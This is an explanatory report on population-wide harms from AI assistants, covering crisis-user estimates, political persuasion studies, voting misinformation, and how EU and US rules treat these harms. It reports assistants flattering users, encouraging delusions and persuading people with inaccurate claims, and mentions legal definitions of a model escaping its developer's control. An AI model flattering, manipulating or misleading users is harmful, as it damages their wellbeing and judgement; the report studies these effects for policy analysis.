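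The trials can separate cause from coincidence but last only weeks, and the survey lasted a year but can't make that distinction. Neither kind of study would clearly show whether an assistant was slowly making its users lonelier over several years. A study of that question would also have to examine differences between users, not just the average. Li and colleagues point to research on teenagers in which social media use was associated with better moods for some, worse moods for others and little change for the rest.

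### Users in crisis

Some users are already seriously ill, or close to it, when they open an assistant. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that, in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people were in more than one group.

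ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week. OpenAI counted anyone whose messages showed possible signs of a crisis, whatever they had asked for. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* made the same calculation but wrongly described these people as turning to ChatGPT for mental health help.

OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, a seventh of the rate per user. A regulator who looked at risk per use would see the lower rate.

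The 560,000 could be much too high. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. When a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 0.02% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would then flag about 0.07% of users, but only about a quarter of those, roughly 144,000 people, would be real cases. These detector figures are invented, and OpenAI's may be better. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

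Anthropic's study of Claude counted conversations instead of people. Besides conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 conversations. They also looked at users who handed their decisions over to the assistant. Some had it write their romantic messages, apparently sent them word for word, and later regretted it because the messages didn't sound like them. They found signs that users had acted against their own values in this way in 0.018% of conversations.

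The risk varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use. An average across all uses can therefore make an assistant look safer than it is for people who ask about their marriage. In the more worrying conversations, users mostly took an active part. They often asked for confirmation of what they already believed, and their claims tended to escalate as the assistant agreed.

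These figures are uncertain too. In a check, more than 95% of the AI model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but one level is the difference between moderate and severe. Because severe cases are so rare, rating even a small share of moderate cases too high could inflate their number a lot. Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations on which users had given feedback, potentially distorting ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know why, but one possibility is that different kinds of people started giving feedback.

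### Why a head count is not a causal effect

Even an accurate count of users in crisis wouldn't measure how many people ChatGPT had harmed. Among 800 million people, many would be psychotic or suicidal in any given week even if ChatGPT had no effect on their mental health. The count could also rise because ChatGPT was helping, if people in despair found it easier to open ChatGPT than to call a helpline and it then persuaded them to call one.

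Comparing the 0.07% with the rate of psychosis in the general population wouldn't help much either. Doctors diagnose psychosis by examining people, whereas OpenAI looks for signs of it in a week of messages. Many people who are ill never mention it to a chatbot. ChatGPT's users may also differ from the general population in age, income and health.

Estimating harm from the head count also requires knowing how often people in crisis get a bad reply, and how much worse off it leaves them than a good one would. If 5% of the 560,000 got a reply that encouraged a delusion, and one in a hundred of those replies made somebody seriously worse, that would be 280 people a week. I made up both percentages, and plausible alternatives could make the total ten times larger or smaller. But the example shows that an assistant could avoid bad replies in nearly all of these cases and still seriously harm thousands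 of people a year.

OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in conversations involving psychosis and mania, suicide or emotional reliance. It doesn't say how common such replies were in ordinary use before or after the update, so the reduction can't be converted into a number of people. The clinicians who judged the replies often disagreed about which were bad, agreeing with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

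Still, the improvement bears on responsibility. A company doesn't cause most of its users' illnesses, but if it could realistically have released a better assistant instead, some of the older version's harm was avoidable.

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 offers a rough test for a causal effect. The company tried the update on a small number of users before launch. If it chose those users at random, as is usual in such tests, it could check whether signs of delusion became more common among them than among people who still had the old version. But with so few users and so little time, only a very large effect would show up.

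## Effects of assistants on shared information and opinion

Researchers could follow one user of an assistant for years and still miss any effect the assistant has on a country's average opinion, the variety of stories its people write or the number of reporters covering its town councils, because these are facts about a population.

The best experiments are on political opinion, because researchers can measure it before and after a conversation. But in most of these experiments, researchers told the chatbot to change people's minds, an instruction that an ordinary assistant doesn't have.

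### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each person rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, talked to one of 19 models that argued for a set position, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people about 9 points toward the model's position, compared with a control group. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

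The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Someone trying to shift a whole population's views therefore wouldn't need a profile of every citizen, because many generic claims would work nearly as well.

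Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had a persuasive effect of 15.9 points. About 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. But people may still have believed them.

The best-known experiment on voting found smaller effects. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the experiment, in which Lin and others had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was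 "not a huge effect", though it is larger than the average effect of a political advertisement. In Massachusetts, a similar chatbot moved opinions on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs by more than 10 points, presumably because fewer people had already made up their minds.

Most of the effect of one conversation fades. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that chatbots were more persuasive than human persuaders, including world champion debaters. Among 2,782 participants contacted again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

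*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago in which 10% of American adults had used AI or planned to use it to decide who to vote for in the 2026 midterms. Suppose each of them had one conversation like those in the Harris and Trump experiment, every chatbot favoured the same candidate, and a third of a 2.5-point shift lasted until election day. By a rough calculation, average support among all adults would rise by about 0.08 points on the 100-point scale. This could matter only in an extremely close race, and the effect would be smaller if some chatbots favoured the other candidate.

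Repeated conversations could add up to more than that. But the calculation assumes that people would sit through a political argument outside an experiment. The participants in these studies were paid, and those in the study of Harris and Trump knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The conversations in the contest with human persuaders typically took 14 minutes, and people might not discuss tax policy with a chatbot for that long without being paid.

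Changing people's opinions also doesn't reliably change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on both political behaviour and attitudes. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that the two effects can be uncorrelated, and that the fact-heavy conversations that change attitudes most do less to make people act. In their own fundraising experiment, talking to a chatbot raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, three times the increase from talking to a professional fundraiser. When the same people got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

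### Assistants without such instructions

An ordinary assistant could still move public opinion if it had a political slant of its own. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes 7,500 scripted conversations between default assistants and simulated users who were identical except for their politics. Each user revealed their politics through small talk, asked about a contested topic such as abortion or Catalan independence, and pressed twice for a direct answer. The assistants behaved very differently from one another, and whether one agreed, argued or declined to answer depended on the product. Their slant also depended on the user's politics.

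An assistant like this could push left-wing and right-wing users further apart without changing average opinion, so a study that looked only for a general slant would miss the effect. However, the audit measured what assistants wrote, not whether users changed their minds.

In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and others had 935 American voters discuss the presidential candidates with Claude, Llama or GPT-4, without telling the models to persuade anyone. Right after the conversation, the Democratic candidate's lead among the participants had grown from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Judging by how quickly other effects faded, much of this change may not have lasted until the election. The models are also several generations old.

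Writing aids may influence opinion more than their modest suggestions would indicate, because people can be exposed to that influence without choosing to discuss politics. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and others asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Their posts leaned toward that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterward. The experiment shows that a company could shift many people's views this way without drawing them into a long argument. Because the researchers deliberately set the assistant to favour one side, it doesn't show that commercial writing aids do so.

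### Correcting and moderating opinions

The same ability to produce relevant facts quickly can correct false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4, which argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. In a 2026 paper, Costello and others report that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracies, so whether belief rises or falls depends on what the model argues for.

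Ordinary use looks fairly harmless so far. Luettgau and others found in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2026) that people who researched political questions with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the web. Using a chatbot may therefore make little difference to what people know if they would otherwise have searched the web, and it could be a clear improvement if they would otherwise have asked a partisan relative.

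Some researchers have also designed chatbots to reduce hostility between parties. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Democrats and Republicans each discussed an issue they cared about with a chatbot that had a party identity and a position on the issue. Challenging their partisan expectations reduced polarisation. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested a similar idea with a feed of posts that defied political stereotypes, but the feed had no clear effect. A conversation might work better because people have to engage with it. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compares conversations in which the AI keeps trying to win with ones in which it looks for common ground. However, these chatbots were built for this purpose, and a default assistant asked to summarise a tax bill may not do anything similar.

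A few companies can change what their assistants argue for, without telling anyone, and reach a large share of voters at once. This is a stronger reason for concern than lawful persuasion, which isn't a harm in itself. So far there is much better evidence that companies could do this than that anyone has done it.

### Whether AI makes people's work more alike

If everyone asks the same assistant for ideas, each person may get a better idea than they would have had alone, but the group may end up with fewer different ideas. Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They had about 300 people each write a very short story and let some see story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories of people who could see up to five ideas about 8% more novel and 9% more useful than those written without AI.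 The less creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another.

To measure similarity, researchers usually have a language model convert each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They treat each list as an arrow in space and compare the directions of the arrows:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

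Here a and b are the two embeddings, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For a set of 100 stories, researchers can average the result over all 4,950 pairs.

An average similarity score is hard to interpret on its own. Two essays that argue for and against a wealth tax may score as similar because they discuss the same subject. The average can also be the same for a hundred stories that are all slightly alike and a hundred that include a few groups of near-copies, though a reader would notice the near-copies.

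*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different language models give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, models asked to write a metaphor about time mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the answers don't really fall into two groups.

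Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the original work compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. For illustration, suppose answers to unrelated prompts have an average similarity of 0.1, people's answers to the same prompt score 0.6, and AI answers to that prompt score 0.7. The AI answers are 0.6 above the unrelated ones, but only 0.1 above what people would have written. They conclude that much of the reported sameness comes from answering the same prompt, although some remains. They found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, and they leave open whether the "hivemind" is real.

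I expect the effect to be smaller in real life than in the story experiment, where everyone had the same short task. A novelist who asks an assistant for help with chapter twelve gives it eleven chapters of her own material. AI may also lead people to write who otherwise wouldn't have. If a hundred new writers add similar stories to a hundred varied ones, the average similarity rises, even though readers still have all the varied stories.

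Similar output from assistants is harmful when variety is useful. A publisher looking for something new is worse off if every manuscript has the same twist. But everyone who asks for the date of an election should get the same correct answer.

### Errors in news answers

Assistants often get the news wrong. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. They found problems in every language, and 45% of answers had at least one significant issue.

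The most common problem was sourcing, which was a significant issue in 31% of answers. An answer can be correct and still credit the wrong newspaper, so the 45% figure is not the share of answers that were false. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants were all below 25%. ASIS International reports that the share of answers to the BBC's questions with significant issues fell from 51% in a study published in February 2025 to 37% in the later one, which suggests some improvement. Both results are old by the standards of this technology.

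The broadcasters' test shows that errors were common, but not how often different users would get the same error. To measure that, the broadcasters would have had to ask each question many times, in the different ways people phrase it, and count how often the same false claim came back. The large gap between Gemini and the other assistants suggests that some faults affect only one product's users.

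### Wrong answers about voting

The most relevant test for elections comes from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR just before the US midterms. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the method. Researchers put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search results, and collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races.

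In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong about some stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance by making them miss a deadline or go on the wrong day. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) cites an example from the NPR story in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Giving a date that is too late is more dangerous than giving one that is too early, since a voter who believes the deadline is earlier than it is can still register.

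Error rates depended more on the product than on the question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. According to McQue, Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website.

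Other tests found different error rates. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on another in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. In Gardner's study, only 5.1% of answers across all questions, including those about candidates, had a clear factual error. The tests used different products, questions and definitions of a mistake, so none of these figures is a reliable error rate for chatbots in general.

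### Why the number of misled voters is unknown

In the poll that Labow reports, 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Multiplying that share by the 13.9% of answers that were wrong gives a meaningless figure of 2.9% of adults, or nearly 8 million people out of roughly 270 million.

The 13.9% figure is about how to vote, while the 21% figure is about candidates and issues. Only 12% of adults had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote. Using that figure and counting only the 5.9% of answers that could mislead a voter lowers the total to about 1.9 million.

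Even this total isn't a count of misled voters, because some of the people who planned to ask a chatbot presumably never did, and others asked several times. If someone asks three questions and each answer independently has a 5.9% chance of being misleading, they have a 17% chance of getting at least one misleading answer, but if the same fault affects all three answers, the chance stays at 5.9%.

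How often voters get wrong or outdated answers also depends on which products they use. The rate would be 10% if they all used ChatGPT and 33% if they all used Claude. The four products without separately reported rates averaged about 7%, assuming each of the seven products supplied equally many answers to the October sample. These four include Google's AI search results, which may well reach more people than the chatbots do. AP-NORC (2026) found that 15% of Americans use AI-powered search results daily, compared with 11% for chatbots.

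The harm also depends on what people do with the answer. A wrong registration deadline doesn't hurt someone who registered years ago, and a voter who sees a different date on a leaflet may check. If a quarter of the 1.9 million relied on the misleading answer, and one in ten of those lost their vote as a result, that would be about 48,000 people. Both fractions are guesses, and the true number could easily be ten times higher or lower.

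The share of people who ask AI about elections is uncertain too. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information, about twice the share in the other poll. The wording of the two surveys probably explains some of the difference.

A company could produce a much better estimate from its own records. It could draw a random sample of real questions about voting, check the answers against official rules for the user's state, and count people instead of answers. It would then need to know whether those people voted, which it could learn by matching them to public voting records, as researchers did in the Facebook voting experiments. To find out whether wrong answers cause people to lose their vote, the company could randomly send some users straight to their state's official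 election website and compare their turnout with that of other users. This would also help voters, because the States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed people to those sites less than half the time.

The experiment would also show what happens when people don't rely on the assistant. People got polling dates wrong before chatbots existed, so an assistant that misleads 5.9% of those who ask could still mislead fewer of them than their neighbours would. It could also exclude some voters more than others. In Gardner's study, 32% of Spanish-language voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

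### Lost visits to sources

Chatbots get much of their information from publishers that depend on readers for income. In the election study, local and regional news outlets supplied 17% of all citations. On questions about attacks on candidates, their share rose to 31%, while the share from reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%. If readers stop at the chatbot's answer, local papers lose the advertising and subscriptions that pay for their reporting.

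People seem to click on search results less often when Google shows an AI summary. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to a Google results page with a summary, compared with 15% when there was no summary. But Google doesn't show summaries at random, and it may show them more often for simple questions, after which people would have clicked less anyway. The summaries may therefore have caused only part of the difference.

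The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human visits to Wikipedia were about 8% lower than a year earlier. It attributed the drop to AI answers in search engines and to young people's move to social video. The foundation had recently changed how it separates humans from bots, which makes comparisons over time less certain.

The strongest evidence that people also contribute less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona et al., 2024) compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was harder to use, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was bad at mathematics then. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites.

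The comparison is helpful because Stack Overflow was already in decline, and some users had long complained about its strict moderators. A gradual decline for those reasons wouldn't explain a sudden gap after ChatGPT's release, although the sites might have drifted apart for other reasons. Posting fell among experienced users as well as beginners, and the quality of the remaining posts didn't clearly rise, as it should have if the only questions lost were repetitive ones that nobody needed to ask again.

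### Models of knowledge collapse

A website that loses visitors to assistants loses knowledge only if contributors stop adding enough to replace what goes out of date. Suppose a site's useful knowledge loses 5% of its value each year, and contributors currently add just enough to make up for it. If assistants take away 25% of the visitors, and contributions fall by the same share, the stock of knowledge will be about 10% smaller after ten years and will eventually settle 25% below its old level. In this model the damage builds slowly, so an assistant could keep giving good answers from old material for years while its sources decayed.

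The argument depends on contributions falling along with visits. This is plausible for a newspaper, which has to pay its reporters, but less so for an encyclopedia, where a small group of enthusiasts may keep writing even if traffic falls. Contributors could also use AI to write more in the same time. If assistants got noticeably worse as their sources decayed, some readers would presumably go back to the sources, which would limit the damage.

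In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), Peterson worries that common ideas could crowd out rare ones. In his model, people can learn from the full range of human knowledge or, more cheaply, from an AI that leaves out the rarest ideas. What they learn becomes the public knowledge that later people start from. When the AI option is 20% cheaper, public beliefs end up 2.3 times as far from the truth as when both options cost the same. This is a good example of aggregate harm because each person's choice to save effort is reasonable.

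The 2.3 figure comes from Peterson's assumptions, and nobody has measured it in the real world. The model assumes that AI gives people a narrower view than they would otherwise get. That may be wrong for someone who would have read only the first search result, and an assistant can find an obscure paper its user would never have found. People in the model can also seek out rare knowledge when they notice it has become valuable, which slows the collapse.

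A more immediate worry is that AI-written material will replace reliable sources. Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots for more than 3,000 voter guides and found that many of the errors came from websites that also seemed to be partly AI-written. Chatbots that cite the same bad website can make the same mistake even if their underlying models have nothing in common. A voter who checked one chatbot against another would then gain false confidence.

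## How current rules treat general-purpose assistants

An assistant that gives thousands of voters the same wrong deadline stays in the AI Act's transparency tier, where its provider mainly has to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. But assistants are also subject to other rules, each with its own threshold.

| Rule | What brings an assistant or its model under it | What the company must then look for |
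|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | More than 10²⁵ operations of training computation, or a Commission decision | Large-scale risks from the most advanced capabilities |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations of training computation | Mass death or injury, or a billion dollars of damage |
| Companies' own safety frameworks | A high enough score on tests of a dangerous capability | Severe harm from that capability |
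| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Effects on health, elections, fundamental rights and other public interests |

Three harms are useful for testing these thresholds. One is steady flattery that leaves many users slightly less satisfied with their friends. Another is a wrong registration deadline that reaches thousands of voters. The third is encouraging a user's delusion, which happens in few conversations but could still hurt many people in a year.

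### Systemic risk under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate duties for the trained models underneath products such as ChatGPT. The heaviest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission's page of definitions limits to risks that meet three conditions:

1. The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models.
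2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale through the companies and products that use the model.

Aggregate harm fits the second and third conditions well, but the first is an obstacle because a model doesn't have to be advanced to flatter people. In a three-week trial, a sycophantic assistant left people less satisfied with their social lives. It used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, which is far behind the best models of 2026. A provider could therefore argue that the harm isn't specific to the newest models. The Commission could reply that better models flatter people more convincingly, but it would need evidence.

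Under the Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The leading assistants almost certainly run on models above that threshold. But the threshold doesn't measure how many people use a model.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider, two of which concern the number of users. Under the first, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The second is the number of registered end users, for which the annex sets no figure. A model that 10,000 small EU firms use for invoices would therefore meet the presumption, but one that 50 million people use as a confidant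 might not if it had few business customers. The Commission could still designate that model using the other criteria.

Recital 110 supports a broad reading. It lists negative effects on democratic processes among the systemic risks and describes the risks as increasing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Recitals only guide interpretation, so this one can't remove the condition about advanced capabilities, but it makes it hard to argue that lawmakers had only weapons and accidents in mind.

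Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to a person's health. A reply that pushed someone into a psychotic crisis could qualify, and a regulator who received every such report could add them up. Slight dissatisfaction in ten million people would never produce a report. Most cases in which an assistant gave someone a wrong deadline would also go unreported, unless the error broke a law that protects fundamental rights.

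### What the Code of Practice singles out

The Act gives providers little detail on how to look for systemic risks. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to supply that detail, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused.

Signatories must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
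- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The Code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Its particular focus is influence that builds over several turns of a conversation and that people can't reasonably detect.

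This rule would cover a government that secretly slanted an assistant before an election, even if each voter's opinion moved only a little. It fits accidental harm badly. When OpenAI's April 2025 update made ChatGPT more flattering, nobody was trying to distort anyone's beliefs, and a wrong registration deadline is a mistake rather than manipulation.

The four risks are a minimum. A signatory must also consider the broad types of risk in the Act's definition, and the Code gives public mental health and democratic processes as examples. The signatory looks at evidence such as incident reports, its own monitoring after release and information from the AI Office, then decides which risks are systemic. The case for calling a risk systemic is stronger if the risk grows with a model's reach or compounds over time, as many aggregate harms do. The case is also stronger if the risk can materialise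 very quickly or if a few people or events can cause disproportionate damage, but neither applies to slow harm to a whole population.

A signatory therefore has to assess the risk from biological weapons whether or not it expects a problem, but it has to assess loneliness only if it has already identified loneliness as a possible systemic risk. The trials on loneliness are inconclusive enough that a signatory could decide in good faith that loneliness isn't such a risk.

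Following the Code doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act. In its July 2026 amendments, the European Union wrote that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, although providers can rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate. So the AI Office could, in principle, still object that a signatory had overlooked a systemic risk outside the Code's four.

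### Catastrophe in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main provision requires developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

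Suppose that over a year an assistant encourages 60 people in crisis to kill themselves, in 60 separate conversations, and all of them do. The total is above SB 53's threshold of 50, but the law doesn't count the deaths together because each is a separate incident. Even without the single-incident condition, the law probably wouldn't cover them, because encouraging suicide is not on its list of conduct.

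The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, and did not expressly require the harm to come from a single incident. It also covered anything a model did without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. Promoting a suicide attempt is a crime in New York, so a lawyer could have argued that 150 deaths from such conduct should be counted together toward the threshold. But the governor signed the Act that December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it largely into line with California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

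Neither state was trying to regulate flattery or wrong deadlines, which would not normally be called catastrophes. California addresses some smaller harms in a separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Such a population-wide count is unusual among these laws, though it measures referrals rather than harm. The law covers a general-purpose assistant only if it counts as able to meet a user's social needs.

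### Companies' own thresholds

Several AI companies have published frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards once a model shows a dangerous capability. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons, cyberattacks and models acting on their own. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, saying it would address the problem through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

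This removal had limited bearing on aggregate harm because the old scale measured how convincing a model's content was. The top level was for content that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. A model that influenced everyone very slightly would have scored low.

OpenAI's 2025 criteria for choosing which risks to track are a bigger obstacle. A tracked risk has to be severe, causing thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The harm also has to be "instantaneous or irremediable". This requirement seems to exclude any harm that builds up slowly enough for the company to step in, however many people it affects. That makes sense for a framework about disasters, as long as someone is also monitoring the slow harms.

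Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The company looks at changes over the course of a person's interactions with the model, so effects that build up in one user could count. But the threshold excludes slight or accidental effects.

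OpenAI does test for some smaller harms outside its framework. After withdrawing the flattering update, it said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. These tests are probably a better defence against aggregate harm than either company's thresholds, but OpenAI decides what counts as a pass and could change that decision.

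### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (VLOSE), making it the first AI assistant to take on the extra duties that status carries under the DSA. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts ChatGPT's search feature at 159.1 million monthly EU users, about three and a half times the threshold.

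According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, the legal definition of a search engine covers an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it converses with users and can also search the web to answer them. The Commission considers this ability to search enough to make ChatGPT a search engine.

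Some question how well the Digital Services Act fits ChatGPT. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, the legal scholar Marco Bassini points out that an intermediary normally passes on other people's content, whereas ChatGPT seems to generate most of its own. Amazon and Zalando have challenged their designations in court, but OpenAI did not contest its own, according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*.

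OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. An early summary, MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), gave the deadline as the end of November.

This threshold does account for scale, because it is a number of users, but it counts only the people who use ChatGPT to search. A companion app with 100 million European users and no web search wouldn't be classified as a search engine. It could be an online platform only if it let users share content with the public.

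### Whether the DSA covers ordinary conversation

If someone asks ChatGPT whether their friends secretly dislike them, and it answers without searching the web, it isn't clear that the new duties cover the conversation. The flattery trials were about conversations like this.

Providers must assess risks from the design or functioning of a service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a whole, and its announcement also refers to powers to investigate "any related system". Search and chat are also hard to separate in practice. Olaizola Rosenblat writes that users no longer have to select a search mode, because ChatGPT automatically determines when a question needs the web.

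Only the search function makes ChatGPT a search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and only search users count toward the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messaging. The legal scholar Tobias Mast, quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), considers the classification reasonable but notes that lawmakers designed the DSA for services that distribute other people's content. He was working from a short press release because the Commission had not yet published its decision.

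According to MLex, a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps. The DSA should cover wrong voting deadlines either way, because they often come from web searches. But flattery and encouragement of delusions mostly happen in conversation, so if the DSA covers only search, OpenAI could leave out much of what the research on repeated use is about.

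The broad reading seems better. A user who asks about a news story and then talks for an hour about how it makes them feel is using one product, and it would be strange for the duties to stop halfway through the conversation. But a court might disagree, particularly since the definition depends on searching.

### What OpenAI will have to assess

OpenAI must assess the same systemic risks as the companies that run the largest feeds, including effects on well-being and elections. A risk can qualify without involving a weapon or a single disaster. Bassini adds that the Commission could require changes to the app, such as emergency mechanisms for users at immediate risk.

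OpenAI must repeat the assessment every year and before launching anything likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) expects this to be harder for AI services, which change quickly and have little guidance to draw on. For instance, OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in its April 2025 update, so the company would probably have concluded that the update had no critical impact. The next annual assessment could have come months after the company withdrew the update.

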